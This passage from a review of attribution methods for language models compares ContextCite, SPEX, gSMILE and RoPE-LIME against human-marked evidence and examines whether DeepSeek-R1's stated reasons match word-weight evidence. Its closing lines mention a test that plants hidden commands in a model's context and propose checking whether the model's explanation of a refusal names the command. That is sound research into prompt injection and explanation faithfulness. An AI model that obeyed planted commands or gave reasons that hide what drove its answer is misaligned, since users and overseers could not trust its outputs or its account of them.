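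These results seem to conflict with ContextCite's success on HotpotQA, partly because ContextCite's tests used rank correlation, which ignores errors in size as long as the order is right. In the Porto example, the surrogate with an R squared of 0.67 has a rank correlation of 0.82. The studies also used different models and ways of removing sentences. ContextCite's weights predicted the effects of deletions less well when the units were words, which fits the finding that interactions matter more at that level.

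At the setting used for the table, SPEX made 16,128 queries for a text of 8 to 11 units. Such a text has at most 2,048 possible masks, so trying every mask would have taken fewer queries. SPEX makes more sense for long texts, where trying every mask is impossible.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of queries about tenfold. They noticed that when a combination of units matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Gradient-boosted trees, which build a prediction from many small decision trees, are good at learning this pattern. ProxySPEX fits such trees to the model's outputs and extracts the important combinations from them. For a text of 64 sentences, the tests would use 768 to 3,072 queries. Over that range ProxySPEX kept improving, while a Lasso surrogate levelled off because it has no terms for combinations, however much data it is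 given.

### Comparisons with evidence people marked

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite only for faithfulness, and Butler and colleagues did the same for ProxySPEX. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed MExGen's explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners, but asked them which explanation seemed to describe the model better, not which evidence they would have marked. The participants judged explanations based on text similarity more faithful than those based on the model's own probabilities, although the probabilities had given more dependable results in the automatic tests.

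Dehghani and colleagues call gSMILE's explanations "human-aligned". They took ten prompts with variations, labelled the critical keywords 1 and all other words 0, and computed the explanations' ROC-AUC against these labels. The scores were 0.84 for GPT-3.5, 0.84 for Llama 3.1 and 0.88 for Claude 2.1. These scores are less impressive than they look, because some keywords can be identified without querying any model. In "What is the meaning of life?", the keywords are "meaning" and "life", so a rule that ranks nouns above other words would score a perfect 1.

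They also treat the correlation between these scores and the models' published accuracy as evidence of faithfulness. The correlation is 0.994, but it is based on only three models, so it isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Even if it were, it wouldn't show that the weights describe what the models used.

Picov and Goru got a much lower score for gSMILE. They marked the five most influential words in each of 50 general-knowledge questions and gave gSMILE and RoPE-LIME 60 altered prompts per question. gSMILE's ROC-AUC was 0.43, slightly worse than chance, and RoPE-LIME's was 0.56. gSMILE's earlier scores may have been higher because of differences in the prompts, the labels or the model (this test used gpt-4o-mini). Whatever the cause, the earlier scores are weak evidence of how gSMILE would do on other questions.

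HotpotQA is a better test because its annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. The table gives ROC-AUC for RoPE-LIME and leave-one-out.

| Sentences | Questions | RoPE-LIME | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

RoPE-LIME agreed moderately with the annotators on most of the questions. The high score in the last row is doubtful because it comes from only 24 questions and because the researchers reported the best of several sampling settings for each row. The third-best setting scored 0.63 on those 24 questions.

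Leave-one-out's scores near or below 0.5 are odd, since deleting a sentence that the answer depends on should make the answer less likely. The model may have learned some of the answers in training, as HotpotQA's questions are about Wikipedia articles. An accurate surrogate would then give the marked sentences little weight for those questions. Asking each question without any supporting text would show how often this happens.

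Kang and colleagues also used HotpotQA's marked sentences. SPEX recovered more of them with fewer queries than two other methods that look for combinations. The comparison did not include a linear surrogate, so it doesn't show that modelling interactions brings explanations closer to human judgement.

Even an accurate surrogate can disagree with HotpotQA's annotators, because they marked sentences that support the right answer, while a surrogate estimates which sentences caused the model's answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also draw this distinction. As with highlights for classifiers, it matters most when the model is wrong.

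The language models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small. Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, which could cause problems for ContextCite. The ContextCite paper gives the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Once the model has written the first sentence, the second follows from it, so deleting the source of the birth year hardly changes the second sentence's probability. Similarly, if the written reasoning already contains the answer, deleting sentences from the source may have almost no effect on the final line. A researcher would need to explain the reasoning as well as the answer.

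### The reasons a model states

Users can also ask a language model for its reasons. Like the free-text reasons that people wrote for e-SNLI, these can include steps that no list of weights could express. But the model generates its reasons as it does any other answer, so they can be wrong, whereas a surrogate's weights come from measured changes in the model's output.

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared stated reasons with word weights, but the weights came from other models. DeepSeek-R1 classified about 100,000 texts and explained each label. Patil trained linear classifiers on word frequencies for the same tasks. For each text, he counted how many of the five words that most supported the linear classifier's label, and how many of the five that most opposed it, appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. The table shows the average share of each group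 that appeared, for one type of linear classifier, logistic regression.

| Dataset | Supporting words, label correct | Supporting words, label wrong | Opposing words, label correct | Opposing words, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| AG News topics | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| WikiOntology categories | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

When DeepSeek-R1's label was correct, its explanation mentioned more supporting words and fewer opposing ones. Patil states that this measures agreement with outside evidence, not faithfulness to DeepSeek-R1. The linear weights describe what predicts the label in the training data, and DeepSeek-R1 may have used something else.

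The pattern could also have a simpler cause. When DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, the linear classifier will often be right, so the two choose different labels. Words that favour DeepSeek-R1's label then count as opposing words because they oppose the linear classifier's label. Explanations that only listed words favouring DeepSeek-R1's label would therefore produce the same pattern. Comparing only the texts on which both models chose the same label would remove this problem.

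Patil checked whether the words mattered to DeepSeek-R1 by deleting them from the news texts. Accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words and 85.4% without random words, a very small difference. Deleting the opposing words raised accuracy to 87.7%, which is better evidence that DeepSeek-R1 responded to at least some of the same cues.

A more direct comparison would fit the surrogate to DeepSeek-R1's own outputs and check whether the model's stated reasons mention the highest-weighted words. If they didn't, either the reasons or the surrogate could be wrong, so the test would also need some texts with a planted cue known to change the answer. ContextCite's test with hidden commands checked only whether the surrogate found the command. A fuller test would also ask the model why it refused and check whether it mentions the command.
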